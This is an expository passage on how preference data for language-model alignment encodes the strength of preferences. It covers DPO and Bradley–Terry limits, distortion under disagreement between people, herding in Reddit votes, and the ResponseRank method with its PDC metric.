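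A large language model might not face such choices, because it has billions of adjustable numbers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, looked for them by following 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Limited capacity could explain this pattern, but poor generalization could also produce it, and a higher loss does not always mean that the model ordered the pair wrongly.

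### One person's priorities across prompts

Whitfill and Slocum also prove a general limit on what order-only data can achieve. In their example, a developer chooses between two whole models. One corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. The other improves the wording of two other answers, with each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is better by 99.6 in total.

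They prove that no algorithm using only the order of responses can always select the developer's favourite from the available models, however many comparisons it receives. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with model 1 better on the first prompt and model 2 better on the second. Two developers rank the responses to each prompt identically, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons produce the same dataset, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one of them does not get their favourite.

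The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences between models are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy the independence axiom from decision theory. Independence means that mixing each of two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the developer prefers. Under these assumptions, a sum of rewards over prompts can represent the developer's preferences.

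The result concerns the strength of one person's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum set aside the problem of combining different people's views. It is also a worst-case result, which shows that every algorithm fails for some developer and some set of available models, but not how often this happens in practice.

The size of a preference matters when the available models force a trade-off between prompts, so that improving the response to one makes the response to another worse. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, a complete ranking of the responses would be enough, as in best-of-N. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the available models as those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained model, so both limited capacity and the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can create this trade-off.

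A second theorem in the paper shows that two reward functions represent the same preferences between models only if multiplying all the rewards in one by the same positive number and adding a constant for each prompt gives the other. Doubling the reward gaps between the cheesecake comments but not between the shower comments therefore changes the developer's priorities.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that how often people choose one response over another can show the size of the preference, because nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, although the second matters far more. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair.

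### Differences between people

A separate limit appears when people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. When someone compares two responses, the chance of choosing the first is the logistic function of $k$ times the difference in that person's utilities. A larger $k$ means that people choose what they prefer more reliably. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the penalty.)

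The aim is a high average utility across all users. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

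This holds even with unlimited data.

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4.595 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

A numerical example shows the kind of population the proof uses. Let $k$ be 4.595, and suppose 18.7% of people assign a utility of 1 to response $a$ and 0 to every other response. The other 81.3% assign 0 to $a$ and 0.1 to every other response. The minority nearly always chooses $a$, while the majority only slightly favours the alternatives, so every comparison comes out at 50% across the population. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish $a$ from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.187, which is 2.3 times their average of 0.081.

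If everyone had the same utilities, enough comparisons would show all the gaps between those utilities, and the distortion would be 1. The bound therefore comes from differences between people. It rises with $k$ because people make fewer errors when $k is larger, and their choices then give less information about how strongly they prefer one response to another.

Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other permitted model beats on average in direct comparisons, reaches the bound. Reward-model training and DPO do worse. Without a restriction on distance from the reference model, their distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, and at most the square of the bound (5.5 when $k$ is 4.595). With such a restriction, their distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. These are again worst cases, and the analysis treats each prompt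 separately.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example that is easier to picture. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours the medium one, which neither A nor B likes much. Groups A and C usually prefer it to the short summary, and B and C usually prefer it to the long one. Under the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so DPO trained on individual votes would favour it only slightly. The same result would appear as a clear win in a majority label from a very large crowd.

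The paper also proves that when there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward. This extends a similar result in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* from the Bradley–Terry model to any continuous model of choice.

Knowing something about who made each comparison can reduce distortion. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that serves different responses to different groups of users and meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is allowed to serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training.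 The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original bound still applies.

An older result on voting shows how much a little information about preference strength could add. In *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019) place voters and candidates at points in a space and measure how badly an outcome serves a voter by the voter's distance to the winner. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so this model is more restrictive than the one with utilities. Distortion is now the voters' total distance to the winner divided by their total distance to the best candidate, the one for whom that total is smallest.

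Suppose 15 voters stand almost exactly halfway between candidates P and Q, very slightly nearer to P, and 14 stand exactly where Q does. If P and Q are one unit apart, P wins by 15 votes to 14, but the voters' total distance from P is about 21.5, nearly three times their total distance of 7.5 from Q. With two candidates, a deterministic rule that uses only each voter's ranking can guarantee at best that the winner's total distance is no more than three times the smallest possible.

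Abramowitz and colleagues measure a voter's strength of preference as the ratio of the two distances. If a rule also uses information about which voters have a ratio of at least about 2.41, the guarantee improves from 3 to 1.83. In the example, such a rule would have to choose Q. A rule that uses only the choices of voters with a ratio of at least 2 can still guarantee 2.

Knowing every ratio exactly improves the guarantee to √2, or about 1.41, and no deterministic rule can do better. The ratios measure the relative strength of each voter's preference, but they do not show whether one voter's distances are larger than another's. A voter one unit from P and two from Q has the same ratio as a voter ten units from P and twenty from Q, although the choice matters ten times as much to the second voter.

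## What a vote count says about strength of preference

Reddit users vote on each comment separately, and they can upvote, downvote or ignore any comment they read. The calculations so far treated the scores as if each voter had chosen between two comments. But everyone who upvoted y4 may also have upvoted y1, in which case the votes don't show that anybody preferred y4. Many of the people who upvoted y1 may never have read y4.

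A reader can also give a comment only one upvote, however much they like it. If readers upvote whatever they find useful, a brilliant answer and an adequate one can therefore get the same score.

### Who saw the comment

A comment's score depends on how many people read it. Suppose $n$ people read a comment, and the share who upvote it exceeds the share who downvote it by $a$. The scoring rule in SHP then gives:

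$$\text{score} = 1 + n\,a$$

If 1,000 people read y1, 80 read y4, and $a$ is 10% for both, the scores are 101 and 9, even though readers liked the two comments equally. The scores would be the same if 1,000 people read each comment and $a$ was 10% for y1 and 0.8% for y4, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Some comments on Reddit are likely to get more readers than others. Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, while popular posts can attract thousands. Votes help decide the order, so a comment with an early lead gains readers, who can then add to its lead.

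Some threads also have more readers than others. Stanford warns that scores are relative, because busier forums and posts produce higher ones. The top comment about shower water has about 60 times as many votes as y1, but that might only be because far more people read that thread.

SHP's timing rule makes the direction of a label more reliable than the size of the vote lead. Once a later comment was ahead, it may have stayed near the top of the thread for days, and its final lead includes any votes it gained from that position. If the two comments appeared within seconds of each other, as in the record about raspberries, the later one had hardly any disadvantage to overcome.

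Reddit does not rank comments by score alone. Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe's explanation of Reddit's "best" ranking. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote might rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, because the first has a much higher rate of approval. Under SHP's rule, their scores would be 10 and 21, so the second comment would get the majority label, and the pair would pass Stanford's suggested score-ratio threshold of 2.

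### How votes attract votes

Readers can usually see a comment's score before they vote on it. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured how much an early vote changes later ones. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site that works much like Reddit. Each new comment automatically received an upvote, a downvote or no vote (UPI, 2013). The choice was random, so differences in quality could not explain differences in the results.

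The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received an automatic upvote. By the end, these comments had ratings 25% higher on average than those in the control group and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

Some readers followed a downvote with their own, and others corrected it with an upvote. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

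An increase of 25% is much too small to explain 101 votes against 9. It could easily explain 15 against 14, because a comment with 14 votes would gain three or four. The figure is the average effect of a single extra vote, and a comment that gets several early votes by luck might benefit more.

The researchers also asked whether the extra upvote changed people's opinions or only attracted a different kind of voter. Taylor reports little evidence that it attracted different voters. The proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so he concludes that changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect. Another part of the effect arose because more people voted on the comments that had received an automatic vote.

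Herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes, varied by topic. MIT News reports that it appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". These results don't show how strong it would be on a forum about baking.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit and found a different pattern. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest comment on a post that was gaining popularity. It then randomly upvoted the comment, downvoted it or left it alone, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the score, excluding the researchers' own vote. A single downvote reduced the average final score by 37.4%, while a single upvote did not significantly raise it. Tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did find a difference for upvoted comments, but not when the program waited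 an hour before voting.

The two sites work differently, which may explain the disagreement. The site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by recency, so a vote could not move a comment up the page. Votes on Reddit do affect a comment's position, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that one downvote was sometimes enough to push a comment out of the 200 that readers see. They had not recorded comment positions, so they could not check.

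Their percentages could also be biased, because the researchers may have lost more comments from some groups than from others. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but the data contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Chance would almost never produce such an imbalance among 96,486 comments.

Both experiments still show that one arbitrary vote can change a final score. Developers have no simple way to correct for this, because the effect depends on the site, the topic and the direction of the vote. Stanford lists herding among SHP's limitations, citing Muchnik and colleagues. It warns that independent votes might have produced different labels, and that a model trained on SHP may not generalize to settings where people vote without seeing the score. It also leaves open whether herding changes a reader's preference permanently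 or temporarily.

### Agreement without strength

Suppose none of these problems existed, and 100 people read both responses in private and voted for one. The count would measure how much they agreed, but not how strongly each person preferred their choice. In the table, a slight preference is worth 1 point and a strong preference is worth 10.

| Voters | Votes, A to B | Average preference for A |
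|---|---|---|
| 100 slightly prefer A | 100 to 0 | +1 |
| 100 strongly prefer A | 100 to 0 | +10 |
| 60 slightly prefer A, 40 strongly prefer B | 60 to 40 | −3.4 |
| 60 strongly prefer A, 40 slightly prefer B | 60 to 40 | +5.6 |

A unanimous vote can come from people who barely mind which response they get. A vote of 60 to 40 can go with a much stronger average preference for A, or with an average preference for B. (Averages like these assume that one person's points are worth as much as another's, which votes cannot establish either.)

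The baking thread contains a plausible case of the first kind. If nearly everyone found y3's detail about gritty teeth a small improvement on y2, y3 might win a direct vote by a large margin, even though it would hardly matter which of the two comments a model learned to write.

### The gap and the noise

Vote shares do track the size of a preference if people make more errors on close pairs, as in the comparisons that Skalse and colleagues studied. Economists and statisticians express this idea with random-utility models. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper mainly about a training method, use a version in which the amount of error depends on the prompt. With the symbols from the earlier formulas, it reads:

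$$U_i = r(x, y_i) + q(x)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $U_i$ is how good response $y_i$ seems to a person at the moment of choosing. The reward $r$ is the same for everyone, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error, and the noise scale $q$ determines how large the errors are for prompt $x$. The person chooses the response with the higher $U$. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a curve with a longer tail on the right, the chance of choosing y1 over y4 is:

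$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_4)}{q(x)}\right)$$

When $q$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula also fits the 100 people who only slightly prefer A, because a slight preference can produce a unanimous vote if the noise is even smaller.

The vote share determines only the gap divided by the noise, $q$. A share of 0.918 fits a gap of 2.42 with $q$ at 1, a gap of 0.242 with $q$ at 0.1, and a gap of 24.2 with $q$ at 10. As Khorasani and colleagues note, multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so more votes cannot separate the gap from the noise.

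This problem is worst when comparing preferences across prompts. People may judge answers to a clear question consistently and answers to a vague one erratically. If $q$ is 0.5 for the clear question and 2 for the vague one, and one pair from each question has a share of 0.918, the gaps are 1.21 and 4.84. A developer who treats the two preferences as equally strong would miss a fourfold difference.

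Gaps in votes are easier to compare within one thread, because all the comments respond to the same prompt. If the noise depends only on the prompt, it changes every gap by the same factor. The gap between y1 and y4 is then 35 times the gap between y2 and y3 for any value of $q$, provided the votes are real comparisons.

Even this rule may fail for near-duplicates such as y2 and y3. A reader in the mood for y2 will probably like y3 too, so the errors for the two comments are correlated and largely cancel in the comparison. With less noise, the same share corresponds to a smaller gap. The model would then overestimate the gap between y2 and y3, although their shares already suggest that it is small.

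One can also read the errors as lasting differences between people rather than as carelessness. Each person then has their own gap, and the share tracks the average gap if personal gaps are spread around their average in the same way for every pair. If the spread is symmetrical, the majority at least chooses the response that is preferred on average. The spread is not symmetrical with 60 slight supporters of A and 40 strong supporters of B, because all the strong feelings are on one side.

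### How much evidence the votes provide

A share by itself does not show how many votes it came from. Suppose again that the votes are independent comparisons, and that each voter favours the first response with an unknown probability θ (theta). If every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, then after $v_1$ votes for the first response and $v_2$ for the second, θ has a Beta distribution:

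$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

This distribution gives the chance that θ is above 0.5, in which case the majority in the sample matches the majority of all potential voters. Its mean is an estimate of θ.

| Votes | Share | Average of θ | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 14 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.57 |
| 14 to 9 | 0.609 | 0.600 | 0.85 |
| 101 to 9 | 0.918 | 0.911 | nearly 1 |
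| 1,005 to 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.54 |

On these assumptions, there is a 43% chance that the label for y2 and y3 marks the less popular comment as preferred. The label for the pair with 2,005 votes is slightly more likely to be wrong, even though that pair has about 69 times as many votes. For y1 and y4, the chance of a wrong label is less than one in a billion billion.

The last two columns measure different things. At 14 votes to 9, the response with more votes is probably the more popular one, but θ could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.41 and 0.78, so the other response could have a small lead. With enough votes, even a tiny lead becomes almost certain. At 51,000 to 49,000, the first response is almost certainly more popular, but only 51% of voters favour it.

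Cho and colleagues use the average of θ in their method. For 14 votes to 9, the average is 0.6, which is moderate mainly because the share of votes is only 0.609. They say there are too few votes to justify a higher value, but correcting for the small number of votes lowers the share by less than 0.01. The correction is larger at smaller counts, such as 2 votes to 0, where it lowers a share of 1 to an estimate of 0.75.

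Herding makes the table overstate the evidence, because a copied vote adds to the count without adding a judgment. If only one vote in ten were independent, 101 to 9 would be about as strong evidence as 10 to 1, which would still give a 99.7% chance that the majority is right. Unequal readership is harder to dismiss because collecting more votes does not remove it.

### Difference, ratio and share

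The choice of measure determines which of these problems affects a developer most. For example, votes of 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 100 have the same ratio, but their margins are 9 and 900 votes.

| Measure | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 9 | 900 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Share | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Reward gap implied by the ratio | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Plausible range for the gap (95%) | 0.47 to 3.84 | 2.10 to 2.51 |

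The difference is 100 times larger for the second pair, although the voters divided in the same proportions. Extra traffic alone could produce that increase, so the difference is a poor way to compare strength of preference across threads. The ratio and the share don't change if traffic increases both comments' votes by the same factor. But they also don't reflect the total number of votes, and the last row shows how much less one can infer from 11 votes than from 1,100.

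The ratio and the share contain the same information, because the share is the ratio divided by one more than the ratio, but they put different distances between preferences. If one pair of responses has a ratio of 10 and another has a ratio of 100, their shares are 0.909 and 0.990, while their implied reward gaps, which are the natural logarithms of the ratios, are 2.30 and 4.61. A training method that uses the share directly would treat the two preferences as almost equally strong, while one that uses the logarithm would treat the second as twice as strong.

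SHP's rule adds 1 to every Reddit comment's score, which distorts the ratio between low scores. Scores of 20 and 2 have a ratio of 10, but they correspond to 19 net upvotes and 1. Scores of 2,000 and 200 have the same ratio and correspond to 1,999 and 199 net upvotes, a ratio still close to 10. Ratios between low scores are also less reliable because they are based on fewer votes.

The ratio still carries some information. Stanford treats pairs with a high ratio as strongly held preferences and says that models predict them more easily. A model sees only the text of the comments, so exposure and luck alone would not easily explain why pairs with higher ratios are easier to predict. But those pairs could be easier because more readers agree about them, even if no reader feels strongly.

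### An audit of rated strength

Some developers ask annotators directly how much better one response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings for more than 40,000 pairs of responses written by language models. Annotators rated the better response as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and made the number negative if that response came first in the pair. The scale had no 0, so they could not declare a tie.

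Even a direct rating depends partly on how people use the scale. The final ratings cluster near 2 and −2 in the parts of the dataset on general questions, science and code, but near 0 in the multilingual part. A final rating can be 0 because it is a rounded average. One company supplied the multilingual annotators and another supplied the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the responses.

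Khorasani and colleagues used this dataset to test whether rated strength predicts agreement. For each pair with at least three ratings, they set aside each annotator in turn. When all the others preferred the same response, they averaged the strength of those ratings and checked whether the held-out annotator also preferred that response. This gave 7,165 usable tests in their development data.

| Average strength of the other ratings | Tests | Held-out annotator agreed |
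|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.98 to 4.32. The difference was similar in the training part of the data, at 4.20 points over 57,566 tests. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength ratings carry relevant information. They add that the audit does not show that the steps on the scale are equal, and that it cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from a larger gap relative to the noise.

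A more serious problem is that the rates of 100% probably result from how Wang and colleagues filtered the ratings. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still showed a disagreement of more than 2. If disagreement means the difference between the highest and lowest rating, −1 can remain alongside 1, but not alongside 2 or 3. The only split left would then be two annotators who find one response slightly better and one who finds the other slightly better.

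A held-out annotator can therefore disagree only in the first group, where the other two annotators both gave the weakest rating. In the second and third groups, at least one of those two gave a 2 or 3, so the filter has already removed any pair with a dissenter.

The numbers in the audit fit this explanation exactly. In the first group, 3.65% of 3,236 tests is 118 disagreements. A pair on which all three annotators favour the same response provides three tests, one for each annotator set aside. A split pair provides only one, because the other two agree only when the dissenter is the one set aside. The audit drew its tests from 2,467 pairs. If 118 of them were split, the number of tests should be:

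$$3 \times 2{,}467 - 2 \times 118 = 7{,}165$$

Khorasani and colleagues report this total. Another 92 pairs in the development data provided no tests, probably because they had fewer than three ratings. NVIDIA, which released the dataset, says it contains ratings from up to three annotators per pair.

Such a filter would make agreement higher in the audit's stronger groups than in its weaker ones even if strength and agreement had been unrelated in the original ratings, as long as some split pairs remained. Testing whether the two are related would require the ratings that Wang and colleagues removed, including those from annotators who strongly preferred opposite responses.

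## How much strength models learn from binary labels alone

A reward model uses one network for every prompt and response, so a label on one pair also changes the rewards of similar responses elsewhere. The best defence of binary labels is that the model can therefore learn a good deal about how strong a preference is from a thousand labels on similar pairs, even though a single label carries no information about strength.

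Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions about baking, each with two comments, one that explains what an ingredient does and one that only reports a habit. One person judges each pair, and the explanation wins 900 times. If the network treats the pairs as alike, the standard loss is lowest when it gives the explanation a 90% chance of winning, which is a reward gap of 2.20. In another 1,000 pairs, the comments differ only in whether they mention gritty teeth, and the one that mentions them wins 520 times, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.08. The two gaps differ widely even though nobody judged a pair twice or rated the strength of a preference.

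In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues describe how reward models can implicitly learn preference strength from binary labels alone. The standard loss favours accurate probabilities, and a neural network tends to give similar responses similar rewards, so the network pools their labels.

Even when judges make no errors, labels can show roughly how much more one feature adds to the reward than another. If readers prefer an explanation to two extra tips, but prefer three extra tips to the explanation, the explanation adds between two and three times as much reward as one tip, assuming every tip adds the same amount. Error-free labels show only an order when a model can set each response's reward independently, but a model that builds rewards from shared features has far fewer ways to fit the same labels.

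### When pooling fails

The 1,000 pairs with explanations also differ in their wording, and a large network trained long enough can use those differences to fit every label, including the 100 opposite ones. The gap for each pair then keeps growing, as it would if that pair were the only one in the dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that training with this loss may not recover the true probabilities when each pair occurs only once with a binary label. They compare the problem to classifiers that become overconfident because their training labels are all certain.

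Pooling also works only when labels vary, and taking the majority vote can remove that variation. Suppose 51% of readers prefer one kind of comment to another, and 10,000 people vote on each pair. The majority would favour that kind of comment in about 98% of pairs. A model that pools these majority labels perfectly would learn a gap of about 3.8, whereas the gap that fits the individual votes is 0.04.

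Majority labels do better when there are few votes. Across many pairs as close as y2 and y3, the labels should be split, so a model that pooled them would learn a small gap. It could then learn a much larger gap for y1 and y4 than for y2 and y3.

What pooled labels reveal is how often people prefer one kind of response, which is agreement rather than strength.

### Why accuracy misses the size of a gap

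Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. For y2 and y3, reward gaps of 0.07 and 20 would each count as one correct answer. Any change to the rewards that keeps their order also keeps the accuracy, so a model could rank every pair correctly even if all its reward gaps were the wrong size.

Calibration error, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with the true ones, is sensitive to the size of gaps. But it also rises when the model gets the order wrong, so a high error could come from wrong gap sizes or wrong order. Doubling all the rewards also changes the error, even though the gap between y1 and y4 remains the same multiple of the gap between y2 and y3.

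Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the Pearson distance correlation, or PDC. One draws many random pairs of items, $X$ and $X'$, and compares the true gap in each pair with the learned one:

$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(\,|u(X) - u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X) - \hat u(X')|\,\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true reward, $\hat u$ is the learned reward, and Corr is the Pearson correlation. Taking absolute values removes the sign of each gap, so the PDC ignores which item is better. The PDC is 1 if every learned gap is the same multiple of the true gap, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. A model that ranked everything backwards could still score 1, so the PDC complements accuracy but cannot replace it.

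Kaufmann and colleagues checked the PDC on 1,000 items with random true rewards. It stayed at its maximum when they flipped the signs of the predicted gaps, but fell to about 0 when they shuffled the gap sizes among the pairs. They conclude that a PDC clearly above 0 means a model has learned something about gap sizes.

That is true, but the model may have learned it from the order alone. If y1 is best and y4 is worst, the gap between them must be wider than any other gap in the thread. If the logarithms of the four baking scores were the true rewards, evenly spaced rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, based only on the order and not the vote counts, would have a PDC of 0.60. If the true rewards of a large set of items follow a normal distribution, evenly spaced rewards in the correct order would have a PDC of about 0.94. Neither figure is from the paper, but both follow from its definition of PDC.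 The shuffling test avoids this problem by moving each gap separately, which is impossible with rewards because the gap between y1 and y4 must equal the sum of the three gaps between neighbours.

The PDC also requires the true rewards, which nobody has for real comments. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its rewards as the truth when testing models trained on smaller parts. This could show how quickly a method approaches the reward gaps of the model trained on the whole dataset, but not whether those gaps are right, because that model also learned them from binary labels.

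### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* mainly contributes a training method that adds a rough signal of preference strength to the binary labels. The signal could be how quickly someone answered, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. The method uses only the order of the signals, so the signals need to indicate which preferences are stronger but not by how much.

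It first sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and puts an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Each comparison's score is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Training then fits rewards that make this ranking likely under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. This model builds a ranking by picking the top item, then the next from those that remain, and so on.

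With the two baking pairs in one group, let $\Delta_1$ be the gap between y1 and y4 and $\Delta_2$ the gap between y2 and y3. The probability of the correct ranking is:

$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor. A ranking with one comparison has probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, so for a single pair the method is the same as standard training.

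When the ranking includes both pairs and all rewards start out equal, the first step pushes y1 and y4 apart with a force of 0.67, and y2 and y3 with a force of 0.17. The standard loss pushes both pairs apart with a force of 0.5.

The loss still has no minimum at finite gaps, because it keeps falling as both gaps grow and the first exceeds the second by more and more. A ranking of two comparisons cannot show that one gap should be 35 times the other. But Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by Suppes and Winet that, under certain conditions, the order of all the gaps in a rich enough set of items determines the gaps' relative sizes.

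Signals from different people may not be comparable. If the signal is response time, for example, someone who reads slowly would seem to have weak preferences about everything. The method can therefore sort each annotator's comparisons separately, or group comparisons by anything else that might distort the signal.

### Simulations with known rewards

To measure the PDC, Kaufmann and colleagues invented items with 20 random attributes each and used a random neural network to assign their true rewards. They then simulated choices and response times in three ways:

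- **Deterministic.** The simulated person always chooses the better item, and the response time depends exactly on the gap.
- **Stochastic.** Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and response times vary at random around a value that depends on the gap.
- **Drift-diffusion.** In this model from psychology, evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold. A wider gap makes the choice faster and more reliable, so one process produces both the choice and the time.

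In each of the two noisy settings, about 8% of choices went to the worse item. The researchers divided the comparisons into five groups and gave each group its own response speed, as if five annotators had made them. They trained small networks on 50 comparisons and repeated the experiment 100 times with new data. As a control, they trained their method on shuffled response times, which left the labels unchanged but made the strength signal meaningless.

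| Simulated choices | Measure | Bradley–Terry | *ResponseRank* | Shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | PDC | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| | Accuracy | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Stochastic | PDC | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| | Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | PDC | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| | Accuracy | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The Bradley–Terry models were trained only on binary labels, but their predicted gaps were clearly related to the true ones. In the deterministic row, the labels contain no errors, so a model could not infer a gap from the error rate. The PDC was still 0.53, the same as with stochastic choices. These models must have learned about the gaps from the order of the items and the items' shared attributes.

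Response times added information that the labels lacked. The new method matched the Bradley–Terry models using 61% to 83% of the data, and it did much worse when the times were shuffled. It is less clear how much of the gain in PDC reflects better estimates of preference strength, because accuracy also rose, and a more accurate ordering tends to raise PDC by itself.

The grouping was essential, because the PDC fell to between 0.33 and 0.42 when the researchers ranked comparisons from all five groups together. The paper's text describes this version as slightly better than the baseline, but it scored below the baseline in all three settings in the tables. The researchers also converted response times directly into gaps. In the deterministic setting, this gave a PDC of 0.70 when the conversion formula was exactly right and everyone was equally fast, but only 0.23 when speeds differed.

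These conditions favour any method that uses response times, because the researchers generated the times from the gaps. Real annotators could take longer for many other reasons.

### Real annotators

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), two crowdworkers and two domain experts independently judged each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. They marked each preference as clear or slight, or declared a tie. The dataset also records how long each annotation took.

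Kaufmann and colleagues removed pairs with very long texts and set aside 2,000 of the rest for testing. They labeled each training pair with one of its four annotations, chosen at random, to imitate ordinary preference data, in which one person judges each pair. They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits. Their main test was RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models with prompts from outside MultiPref.

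| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| The annotator's own rating, clear or slight | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. With it, the method matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The gain from the annotators' own ratings could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Only two ratings were available, and most preferences were slight, so a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different rating and the method treated them in the standard way.

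Ordering by response time was no better than a random order. The correlation between time and agreement was −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a typical annotator's work, so faster answers were only very weakly associated with stronger agreement. The recorded time also included rating each aspect and writing justifications, which probably hid any difference in how quickly annotators decided.

The paper's agreement score combines how much people agree with how strong they say their preferences are. Each clear preference counts as 1, each slight one as 0.5, and each tie as 0. The score is the total for one response minus the total for the other, divided by four. It is therefore 0.5 both when four people slightly prefer the same response and when three people clearly prefer one response and a fourth clearly prefers the other.

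This signal also gives the method an advantage over the baseline, because it uses all four annotations while the baseline uses only one. The extra information alone does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers turned the same agreement scores into soft labels for the standard loss, the RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 (p = 0.314). Something about ranking the comparisons made the information more useful, at least with these settings. But the ranking has to be fairly reliable. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, the method fell below the baseline.

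The baseline also showed signs of memorizing its labels. Its accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs fell from 74.2% after two passes through the training data to 70.9% after three. Even a random ranking raised the three-pass accuracy to 72.2%, so some of the improvement on MultiPref may come from the ranking loss limiting memorization. On RewardBench 2, the baseline did better with three passes than with two, and the 3.0-point gain is measured against the three-pass score.

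These results don't directly show whether the new reward models had more accurate gaps, because the scores mostly reflect whether a model ranks better responses first. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 may be an exception. Agreement helped there too, which Kaufmann and colleagues see as a sign of better calibration.

### Control tasks

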